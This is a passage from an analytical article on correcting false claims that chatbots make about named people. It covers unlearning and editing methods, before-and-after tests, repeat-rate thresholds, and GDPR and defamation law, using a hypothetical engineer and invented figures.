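A model can still give a false answer after successful retraining. When Reisizadeh and colleagues asked the retrained model for the full name of an invented author born in Tel Aviv, it answered "Amos Golan" instead of "Moshe Ben-David". It had lost the fact and gave a plausible name instead. A model retrained without the articles about Tarrant might still guess Lyon based on her first name.

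Magnussen and Böhme suggest training models to decline questions about people who aren't famous, or penalizing wrong answers about people more heavily. Either approach would address guesses about everyone at once, but the first would also make the model decline honest questions about Tarrant's bridges.

### Removed content can return

Developers often keep training a model after correcting it, and this can undo the correction. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that further training on harmless text can bring back removed content even if the text doesn't contain it. Earlier researchers had attributed this to text on related subjects. Yoon and colleagues found that having a similar sentence structure to the removed content mattered more, even when the new text was about other people.

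They think this happened because unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers and affected the names less, so the names came back once later training restored the phrasing. They then reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning. This made the content much less likely to return and did less damage to the facts the model should keep, raising the average score on those facts from 0.16 to 0.31. That is still low, but rewording the questions takes little work, and a developer who has already written varied questions to measure the repeat rate has much of the material.

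Other methods have the same weakness. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that after gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training, models quickly recovered the removed content when trained on it again. The paper's own method resisted this better, though not as well as full retraining. Training on the removed content again is a harsher test than ordinary further training, but a developer could do it by accident if the false article about Tarrant is still in the next batch of data.

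It is unclear how far any of this applies to commercial chatbots. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, found no commercial product that offered it or claimed to use it.

### Replacing the false answer

Editing fits Tarrant's case better because it is meant to replace Lyon with Leeds. Many tests of editing provide little evidence of whether it can correct a false claim, since they never check whether the model was wrong beforehand. In three common datasets, Llama 2 7B answered 37 to 61 percent of the questions correctly before any edit.

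In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a test, HalluEditBench, from questions that models had answered wrongly. They used about 2,000 errors for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested seven methods of correcting them, including ROME. One form of fine-tuning that scored almost 100 percent on older datasets corrected only about 60 percent of the errors in two of the models.

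The two methods that did best on the original questions did not change the model's weights. GRACE stores corrections in a separate memory and applies them when a matching question arrives. It did very well on the original wording but made answers to other forms of the question worse. In-context editing puts the correct fact in the prompt, and it was the only method that clearly helped with other forms of the question, such as rewordings and yes-or-no questions.

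In-context editing is also the closest of these methods to a change in retrieval, where the system would fetch a page stating that Tarrant was born in Leeds. But the experiment supplied the right fact every time, whereas a search engine may not find the page. When a user repeatedly told the model that its corrected answer was wrong, in-context editing and GRACE held up poorly, while ROME and the related method MEMIT held up well on two of the three models.

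Editing one fact about a subject often changed the model's answers to unrelated questions about the same subject. HalluEditBench measured how often those answers stayed the same, and for five of the seven editing methods the rate was below 40 percent on Llama 3 and Mistral. Some of the changed answers may have been wrong before the edit, so the rate isn't a pure measure of damage. Still, a developer who corrects the birthplace a model gives for Tarrant could easily change the employer it gives for her too.

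Two later studies try to make replacement more thorough. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) suppresses the wrong answer, or the mistaken beliefs behind it, while strengthening the right one. It reports fewer errors and no loss of overall performance. *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) uses a database of linked facts to generate further edits, so that changing a person's birthplace would also change their country of birth. This improved answers to questions that combine several facts.

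### A before-and-after test

A fair test of a correction needs question wordings that the developer hasn't seen. If the developer builds the correction from the same five wordings that the evaluator uses afterwards, a good result may show only that the model no longer repeats the false claim when asked in those five ways. The evaluator should keep some wordings back and ask all of them before and after the correction.

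| Ask about | To detect |
|---|---|
| Tarrant's birthplace, in the wordings the developer used | Whether the correction works at all |
| Her birthplace, in wordings kept back | Whether it carries over |
| True facts about her | Damage to the rest of her record |
| Other people named Odile or Tarrant | Spread to similar names |
| People who really were born in Lyon | Loss of true answers |

The evaluator should include an incomplete sentence among the wordings kept back, because RWKU's fill-in prompts revealed so much. *Cascade* (2026) has templates for incomplete sentences and for indirect prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by a name. The evaluator should count answers to indirect prompts separately, as with biographies. If users can turn reasoning on and off, the evaluator should test the product both ways, as with web search.

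As in a large screen, the evaluator must choose the claim before collecting a new batch of answers for the first measurement. A developer who still has the uncorrected model should rerun it alongside the corrected one with the same settings.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer edits a model to replace Lyon with Leeds. The evaluator has ten neutral wordings, five of which the developer used, and collects 30 answers to each wording before the edit and 30 after. The numbers are invented.

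| Answer | Used wordings, before | Used wordings, after | Kept-back wordings, before | Kept-back wordings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon (false) | 138 | 0 | 132 | 18 |
| Another wrong place | 6 | 9 | 9 | 24 |
| Leeds (true) | 6 | 126 | 9 | 78 |
| No place | 0 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

After the correction, the chatbot did not repeat the false claim in any of its 150 answers to the wordings the developer used, so the rate for those wordings is below 2 percent with 95 percent confidence. The rate for the other wordings is 12 percent. All 18 repeats came from one prompt, "Odile Tarrant, structural engineer, was born in ___", which has a rate of 60 percent. Someone who asks the chatbot to finish a draft profile would still read the false claim more often than not.

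Across all ten wordings, the repeat rate fell from 90 to 6 percent. But 17 percent of the answers still gave a false birthplace, because other wrong places became more common. Tarrant might reasonably care more about the 17 percent.

The evaluator then looks for side effects:

| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True facts about Tarrant with a correct majority answer | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
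| "Leeds" as the birthplace of invented people named Odile | 1% | 22% |
| Correct birthplace for other people born in Lyon | 88% | 86% |
| "Lyon" for a violinist also named Odile Tarrant, who was born there | 80% | 5% |

The edit has also changed what the model says about other people named Odile, and the model now gives a false birthplace for the violinist or none. The result for people born in Lyon is reassuring.

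The fall from 17 true facts to 13 is harder to judge. Suppose the model lost five facts and gained one. If losses and gains were equally likely, at least five of six changes would be losses about 11 percent of the time, so the fall could be due to chance. With five changes, all five would be losses only 3 percent of the time. Twenty facts are therefore enough to reveal serious damage but not much else, and the model may not get 20 facts right about a private person even before the removal.

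The developer should try again with more varied text, including incomplete sentences, and add other people named Odile to the examples to leave unchanged. The evaluator will then need to hold back new wordings, since the developer now knows about the prompt that failed.

A successful result holds only for the version tested. A new model trained from scratch won't contain the edit, and further training may weaken the edit in the existing model. A shorter test after each update would catch many cases in which the claim returns, as James Keene alleges happened to him. Asking each of the ten wordings six times gives 60 answers, which is enough to rule out an average rate of 5 percent if none repeats the claim. If "Lyon" came back under a single wording at a rate of 60 percent, six answers would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. At 30 percent they would miss it about 12 percent of the time,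 so the evaluator should ask any wording that has failed before more than six times.

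## What level of repetition should trigger a correction

Researchers have used different thresholds to separate an ordinary error from a stable false claim. Tan and colleagues required the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. Staufer's WikiMem has a strict count, which in one description requires the value to rank first under all 11 wordings, and a lenient count, which requires this under at least one. The researchers chose these thresholds to sort errors in experiments, not to determine when a developer should correct a claim about a real person.

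The choice of cut-off greatly affects whether a claim triggers a correction. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for Odile Tarrant's birthplace in five wordings, three times each, and the repeat rate for "Lyon" is the same for every wording. The table shows the chance that the claim meets each of three cut-offs.

| Repeat rate | In all 15 answers | In most answers under every wording | In at least one answer |
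|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 14% |
| 10% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 79% |
| 50% | almost 0 | 3% | over 99% |
| 90% | 21% | 87% | over 99% |
| 99% | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |

A developer who waited for a false claim to appear in all 15 responses would usually leave uncorrected a claim that nine in ten readers see, but acting on any appearance would often mean correcting claims that one in ten readers sees.

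Collecting more answers makes the "all" cut-off harder to meet and the "any" cut-off easier, even though the model hasn't changed. In 100 answers, a claim with a repeat rate of 99 percent has only a 37 percent chance of appearing every time, and a claim with a rate of 1 percent has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once. A cut-off based on the lower bound of the repeat rate avoids this problem because the bound moves closer to the true rate as answers accumulate.

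### What regulators have written

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no repeat rate above which a company must correct a claim. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) comes closest to setting a threshold. In it, the European Data Protection Board, which works to keep national regulators' use of the GDPR consistent, advises them to treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting that data out is "insignificant", whether someone extracts it directly or obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The opinion doesn't give a numerical limit for "insignificant".

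This test decides whether data protection law applies to the model itself, not when a claim should be corrected. But it requires the likelihood to be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used in training, and a test for false claims needs the same condition. A model that makes false claims in an average of 0.1 percent of its answers about people could still give Tarrant's birthplace as Lyon in 90 percent of its answers about Tarrant.

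The EDPB also accepts that regulators may expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only a company's employees can use. It warns that a model's success against known attacks is evidence only of its resistance to those attacks. Similarly, if a model doesn't repeat a false claim when a question is reworded, that is evidence only about the rewordings tested.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission may have to be more specific, because it is now handling the complaint that the privacy group noyb filed for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, according to Meyerdierks and Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026). The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers five years of supervising AI. Its chapter on AI technologies has headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions.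 It has none for accuracy, though another section may cover it.

Developers and standards bodies may have set their own thresholds. The developers of Apertus 1.5 judged its defamation results against those of other open models when they decided that the results should not block its release.

### Any false statement is enough

Data protection law gives the strongest support to the view that a single false answer should trigger a correction. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires personal data to be accurate and companies to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data about themselves corrected, and Article 17 lets them have data erased on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing.

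None of these articles mentions how often an error occurs. Digital Health and Care Wales' *Data Accuracy* notes that under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, data are inaccurate if they are wrong or misleading about any fact. A credit agency that sent a bank one false report about a customer could hardly defend itself by saying that its next 99 reports were right.

Noyb has applied this reasoning to a minor error. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) describes an earlier complaint in which noyb asked for a wrong date of birth to be corrected. Staufer and colleagues similarly argue that the harm often lies in attaching a claim to a named person, and that inconsistent answers do not remove that harm.

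No language model could meet the standard, though, if it were applied literally. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a particular false claim about someone each time it answers, the claim has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 2,995 answers. Binns and Edwards add that nobody can check every possible prompt, whereas the operator of a simple database can check every possible query. A developer could therefore never prove that the claim was gone.

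After ChatGPT falsely told people that the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff was dead, OpenAI responded with what he reported was a filter on his name. Hanff considered the filter inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 altogether. Binns and Edwards think it unlikely that one person could shut down ChatGPT, although the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models in several cases of harm to consumers.

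Much depends on what counts as a "reasonable step". A taskforce of European regulators has suggested warning users that ChatGPT's text may be biased or made up, and explaining that it generates answers by probability. Binns and Edwards consider both measures inadequate because people will be more likely to believe chatbots as they improve. Filters, edits and changes to retrieval go further than a disclaimer but not as far as deleting the model. A regulator could reasonably expect more of these measures for a claim that appears in 90 percent of answers than for one that appears in 0.1 percent. On that reading, the duty to be accurate applies at any repeat rate, but the effort it requires may depend on the rate.

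### Whether a model contains personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data, and Denmark's took a similar position. On this view, the right to correction would apply to a developer's training data but not to the model itself.

Hamburg argues that a model contains only fragments of words, such as "Mü" and "ller", and numbers that describe how the fragments tend to combine. Binns and Edwards answer that tokens are often whole names. GPT-4 treats "Müller" as a single token, and the model represents it differently in a sentence about a politician than in one about a footballer. They add that encrypted text is also unreadable but remains personal data for anyone who holds the key. They also cite Meng and colleagues, who located particular facts inside a model, and note that data protection law covers any processing of personal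 data, not just storage.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concludes that models trained on personal data cannot always count as anonymous, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the weights. Regulators therefore have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. The EDPB adds that a model's outputs may be inaccurate because the model infers them statistically.

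Binns and Edwards concede part of Hamburg's argument. If no Mia Müller appears in the training data, and a model writes that Mia Müller has lied because it associates both "Mia" and "Müller" with liars, they might accept that the sentence refers to nobody and is not personal data, even if real people have that name. Such a sentence is a default guess, so a name control could matter legally as well as technically. If a model answers "Lyon" for every woman named Odile, its developer could argue that the answer was not about Tarrant.

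I would expect Tarrant's lawyers to object that the readers were asking about her.

  

Jansen and Meyerdierks suggest a different test, in which a false output counts as personal data if it appears factual rather than fictional. Under that test, "Odile Tarrant was born in Lyon" would be personal data regardless of why the model wrote it. The dispute over whether the model itself contains personal data also affects which corrections are sufficient. If it does, the developer may have to change the model, but if only the output is personal data, a filter that reliably stops the claim may satisfy the law.

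### Repetition shows a defect

The first reason to wait until a claim recurs before correcting it is that a claim repeated more often misleads more people. If 1,000 people ask where Tarrant was born, a model that answers "Lyon" 90 percent of the time misleads 900 of them, while one that does so 1 percent of the time misleads ten. The ratio is even larger among people who check the answer by asking again in a separate conversation, who will get "Lyon" both times 81 percent of the time at the higher rate and 0.01 percent at the lower.

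Repetition also gives the developer a specific error to repair. If the model has linked Tarrant with Lyon, knowledge editing can help. If the model is spreading its guesses over 50 cities, removing Lyon leaves 49 others. The developer would instead have to make the model decline to answer more often, and a single complaint is unlikely to justify that.

Staufer and colleagues come close to this view when they list stability across prompts and random seeds as one thing that could count as adequate evidence, but they don't make it a condition for correcting a claim.

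A threshold based only on repetition leaves out what the claim is and how many people ask about the person. A false claim in 1 percent of answers about a public figure misleads 10,000 people if a million ask, while one in 90 percent of answers about Tarrant misleads 180 if 200 ask.

### Severity comes first

Tarrant could lose a contract the first time a client reads a false claim that she took bribes, even if the model makes that claim only once in a hundred answers, while "Lyon" may never harm her.

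Binns and Edwards propose that if developers can't satisfy every request without badly degrading their models, a proportionality test could rank the requests by how serious the violation of rights is and how much harm the claim does. Libel law also takes harm into account. In England, the Defamation Act 2013 requires claimants to show serious harm. In the United States, courts can presume that a statement did damage if it falls under defamation per se, a category that traditionally includes accusations of serious crime. Bot Mutiny reports that James Keene's amended complaint has a single count, for defamation per se.

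Google's handling of requests to remove search results shows that sorting by category is practical on a large scale. According to a 2019 study cited by Staufer, people asked Google to remove an average of 47,000 links a month. Google approved between 48.2 and 96.8 percent of requests in categories such as crime, home address and sexual orientation, but only 3.4 to 34.4 percent in others, such as political and professional information. These rates reflect more than severity, because Google also has to consider the public interest, and many of the pages were presumably accurate.

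Ranking claims by severity is hard. Staufer and colleagues point out that publishing a trait such as religion or sexual orientation may be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. Binns and Edwards describe a website that attributed a made-up quotation about robot actors to Binns and wrongly placed him at Cambridge instead of Oxford. They assume without proof that a language model wrote the text. They call the example relatively trivial, but later say that the false quotation could have damaged his career.

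Rare accusations are also hard to find, because ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 answers for each person and each accusation. A developer therefore can't promise to find every severe claim, but it can promise to act on the ones it learns of.

### Notice starts the clock

A developer usually can't tell that "Lyon" is wrong, because no reference work records where most private people were born. Tarrant knows it is wrong, and she can send the developer a copy of the answer and proof of her true birthplace, so the developer then has a specific claim to check.

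Under Article 18(1)(a) of the GDPR, someone who contests the accuracy of their personal data can have its use restricted while the company verifies it. Companies typically have one month to answer a request for erasure and can extend that by two more months. Guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organizations to consider challenges to accuracy carefully and, as good practice, to keep a note of them.

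Notice matters in libel law too, though the cases that Binns and Edwards discuss predate chatbots. An English judge held in 2009 that Google did not publish the snippets of text in its search results, even after someone had complained about them. In a later case about content Google hosted for others, the Court of Appeal held that the company could become a publisher of that content once it had notice. EU law protects hosts that promptly remove unlawful content once they know about it, but Binns and Edwards report a scholarly consensus that this protection should not cover companies whose models write the text. Removing a claim after a complaint may therefore not excuse a developer from liability for answers its model had already given.

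In the United States, what the company knew can decide a case. Public figures must prove actual malice, while private people usually need to prove only negligence, or a lack of reasonable care. The actual malice standard looks secure for now. Techdirt's *actual malice* page reports that in mid-2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal seeking to overturn it.

A detailed notice makes it harder for a company to claim it didn't know about a false statement. Keene's allegation that Google's false statements continued after he complained is therefore central to his case, though he has not proved it. Google tried and failed to have Robby Starbuck's suit dismissed. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls Starbuck's theory of actual malice "sensational", and its subtitle refers to a chatbot that "allegedly rats out its maker". Repeat rates measured before and after each notice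 would be better evidence of how a company responded than anything its chatbot said.

A standard based on knowledge gives developers a reason not to test their models for stable false claims, because testing creates a record of what they knew. Deliberately avoiding the truth can also amount to actual malice, but the incentive to test is still weak.

Relying on notice alone also leaves out everyone who doesn't know what a chatbot tells others about them. And some notices will be false, because people also have reasons to dispute true claims.

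### A rule based on costs

Repetition, severity and the size of the audience can go into one calculation. Let r be the repeat rate, N the number of times people will ask the question before the developer replaces the model, h the average harm each time someone reads the claim, and c the cost of correcting it. The claim will appear in about r × N answers and do r × N × h of harm. If a correction removes it completely, the correction is worth making when

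r × N × h > c

Dividing both sides by N × h gives the repeat rate at which to act:

r > c / (N × h)

No single repeat rate works as the threshold for everyone, because the right-hand side of the rule depends on the person and the claim. The table applies the rule to Tarrant and to an invented public figure over one year, using made-up amounts for both. The correction costs more for the public figure because, as Binns and Edwards point out, a model has usually learned about well-known people from more sources.

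| False claim | Questions a year | Harm per reading | Cost of correction | Act if the repeat rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarrant's birthplace | 200 | €0.10 | €1,000 | Never |
| Tarrant took bribes | 200 | €200 | €1,000 | 2.5% |
| Public figure's birthplace | 1,000,000 | €0.10 | €5,000 | 5% |
| Public figure took bribes | 1,000,000 | €200 | €5,000 | 0.0025% |

For Tarrant's birthplace, the harm is at most €20 a year even if every answer is wrong, so a correction is never justified under the rule. The accusation against her is worth correcting if at least 2.5 percent of answers repeat it, and 119 answers without the claim are enough to rule out a rate that high. For the accusation against the public figure, the threshold is one answer in 40,000. Ruling out that rate would take about 120,000 answers, so a developer would have to search its logs of real conversations or filter such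 accusations in general.

Few corrections remove a claim completely, so r should be the fall in the repeat rate rather than the rate itself. Even the fall can overstate the benefit, because the model may switch to another false claim. In the worked example of an edit to Tarrant's birthplace, the rate for "Lyon" fell by 84 points, but the rate for all false birthplaces fell by only 78. The developer should use the smaller figure and count any damage to other facts or other people against the correction.

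### Where the cost rule fails

The number of questions is often unknown. Tarrant can't find out how many people ask about her, and a developer counting questions in its logs may miss an employer who uploads a list of 50 applicants without asking about any of them by name. If the number could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000 a year, the threshold for the bribery claim could be anywhere from 25 percent down to 0.25 percent.

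The rule also protects people least when few others look them up. If three people a year ask about Tarrant, the bribery claim does at most €600 of harm a year on these figures, and the rule would leave it uncorrected even if it appeared in every answer. Yet one of the three might be deciding whether to hire her. The average of €200 per reading describes the harm poorly, because most readings do none and an occasional one loses someone a job.

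Some of the cost may fall on the person the correction is supposed to help. Blocking Tarrant's name might cost a developer €10 and so look like the best correction available. If clients can no longer find her work and she loses €3,000 in fees, the real cost is €3,010, and the threshold for the bribery claim rises from 0.025 percent to about 7.5 percent. The developer would not know about her loss unless it asked her. Nobody would think to ask the other people named Odile Tarrant, who would lose out too.

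Treating each person separately can also make a worthwhile correction look too expensive. Suppose false claims do €5 of harm a year to each of a million people. If correcting the claims about one person costs €1,000, no individual correction is worth making. But the developer might be able to spend €2 million training the model to decline when it lacks information, which could prevent most of these claims and up to €5 million of harm a year.

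Unlearning has a similar pattern. Binns and Edwards cite an experiment in which removing the first 0.8 million documents badly damaged a model's performance, but continuing to 3.3 million did little more damage. If that holds for requests about people, how much one more correction harms performance depends on how many the developer has already made. They caution that the experiment removed documents, and that one document can mention many people.

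Finally, a person's right to a correction is not supposed to depend on whether it is worth the company's money. Article 16 makes no exception for expensive corrections. Article 17 mentions the cost of implementation only where a company has made data public and must tell other companies that the person wants it erased.

### An illustrative scheme

A developer could instead set different thresholds for different kinds of claim and lower them once the person has complained. The scheme below is an original illustration that no regulator has adopted, and its cut-offs are matters of judgement.

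The developer asks about the claim in 30 neutral wordings, using each wording once, in a new conversation at the product's normal settings. If the claim came from an earlier batch of answers, the developer counts only the new answers.

| Severity of the false claim | Developer finds it | Person reports it with proof |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, such as a crime, fraud or a false report of death | Act on one answer | Act on one answer |
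| Moderate, such as employer, qualifications or marriage | Act at 5 of 30 | Act if it recurs at all |
| Minor, such as birthplace or year of graduation | Act at 20 of 30 | Act at 5 of 30 |

If a model repeats a claim in 5 of 30 responses, the lower bound on its repeat rate is above 5 percent. If it repeats the claim in 20 of 30, the lower bound is just above 50 percent. When someone reports a severe claim without proof that it is false, the developer blocks answers that assert the claim while checking it, much as Article 18 of the GDPR provides. For other claims, the developer checks the claim before blocking any answers.

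The developer uses name controls to choose the kind of correction, asking the model the same questions about at least 19 comparison names. If "Lyon" appears in 27 of 30 answers about Tarrant and hardly ever for the others, the developer can edit that association or supply the right birthplace through retrieval. If it appears just as often for other women named Odile, an edit for Tarrant would leave the same error in answers about the others, and the model needs to decline or express doubt when it has only a name to go on. Being a default guess never exempts a claim from correction, because a model that accused everyone with a certain kind of name of fraud would do more harm than one that accused only Tarrant.

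Suppose a client sends Tarrant a single answer that falsely accuses her of taking bribes. The developer blocks answers that make the accusation, then asks the model its 30 questions with the block switched off. If the accusation never appears, the rate is probably below 10 percent and there may be no specific association to edit. The developer then keeps the block and investigates why the model answers such questions about private people. If the accusation appears 12 times, the developer looks for a source, such as articles about a bribery case in which she was a witness.

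After any correction, the developer runs the before-and-after test with wordings it has kept back.

### Objections to the scheme

The most serious objection is legal. If Tarrant reports, with proof, that a model gets her birthplace wrong, and the error appears in 3 of 30 answers, the scheme would not trigger a correction, although Article 16 sets no minimum rate of repetition. A developer might argue that pursuing a minor error at that rate goes beyond "every reasonable step", but could easily lose. It would be safer to use the thresholds for reported claims only to decide which corrections to make first, and to make all of them within the legal time limit.

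The scheme also leaves out the number of readers. If a public figure's birthplace is wrong in 10 of 30 answers and a million people ask, about 333,000 get the wrong answer, but the developer has no duty to act until somebody complains. Lowering the threshold for names that appear often in the logs would fix this, but it would also give famous people better service than private people, who have fewer ways to correct the record themselves.

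If a developer acts on one severe answer, a large screen will produce many false alarms. With 10,000 names and 30 questions each, even an automated judge with a specificity of 99 percent would wrongly flag about 3,000 answers, which people would have to read. The judge would also flag accurate reports of convictions, which the developer could recognize only by checking court records or news articles.

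People could abuse the right to have a claim blocked while the developer checks it. For example, a candidate with a real conviction could dispute it a month before an election. Article 17 protects freedom of expression by limiting the right to erasure, and Article 18 allows some continued use of disputed data for important reasons of public interest. A developer could therefore leave well-sourced claims about candidates and office holders in place during the check, though it would risk sometimes repeating a false one.

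Binns and Edwards object more broadly to remedies that depend on individuals, because even if every complaint succeeded, a great deal of false text would stay in circulation and some of it would end up in the training data of later models. They propose a public duty on developers, and on companies that use their models, to take reasonable care not to produce such text. A regulator enforcing that duty would probably look at error rates across many people, which would help those who never learn what a chatbot says about them. But an average can improve while the answers about one person stay the same. If the model's error rate for birthplaces fell from 10 to 5 percent across 10,000 people, Tarrant could still be among the 500 or so for whom it was wrong every time.
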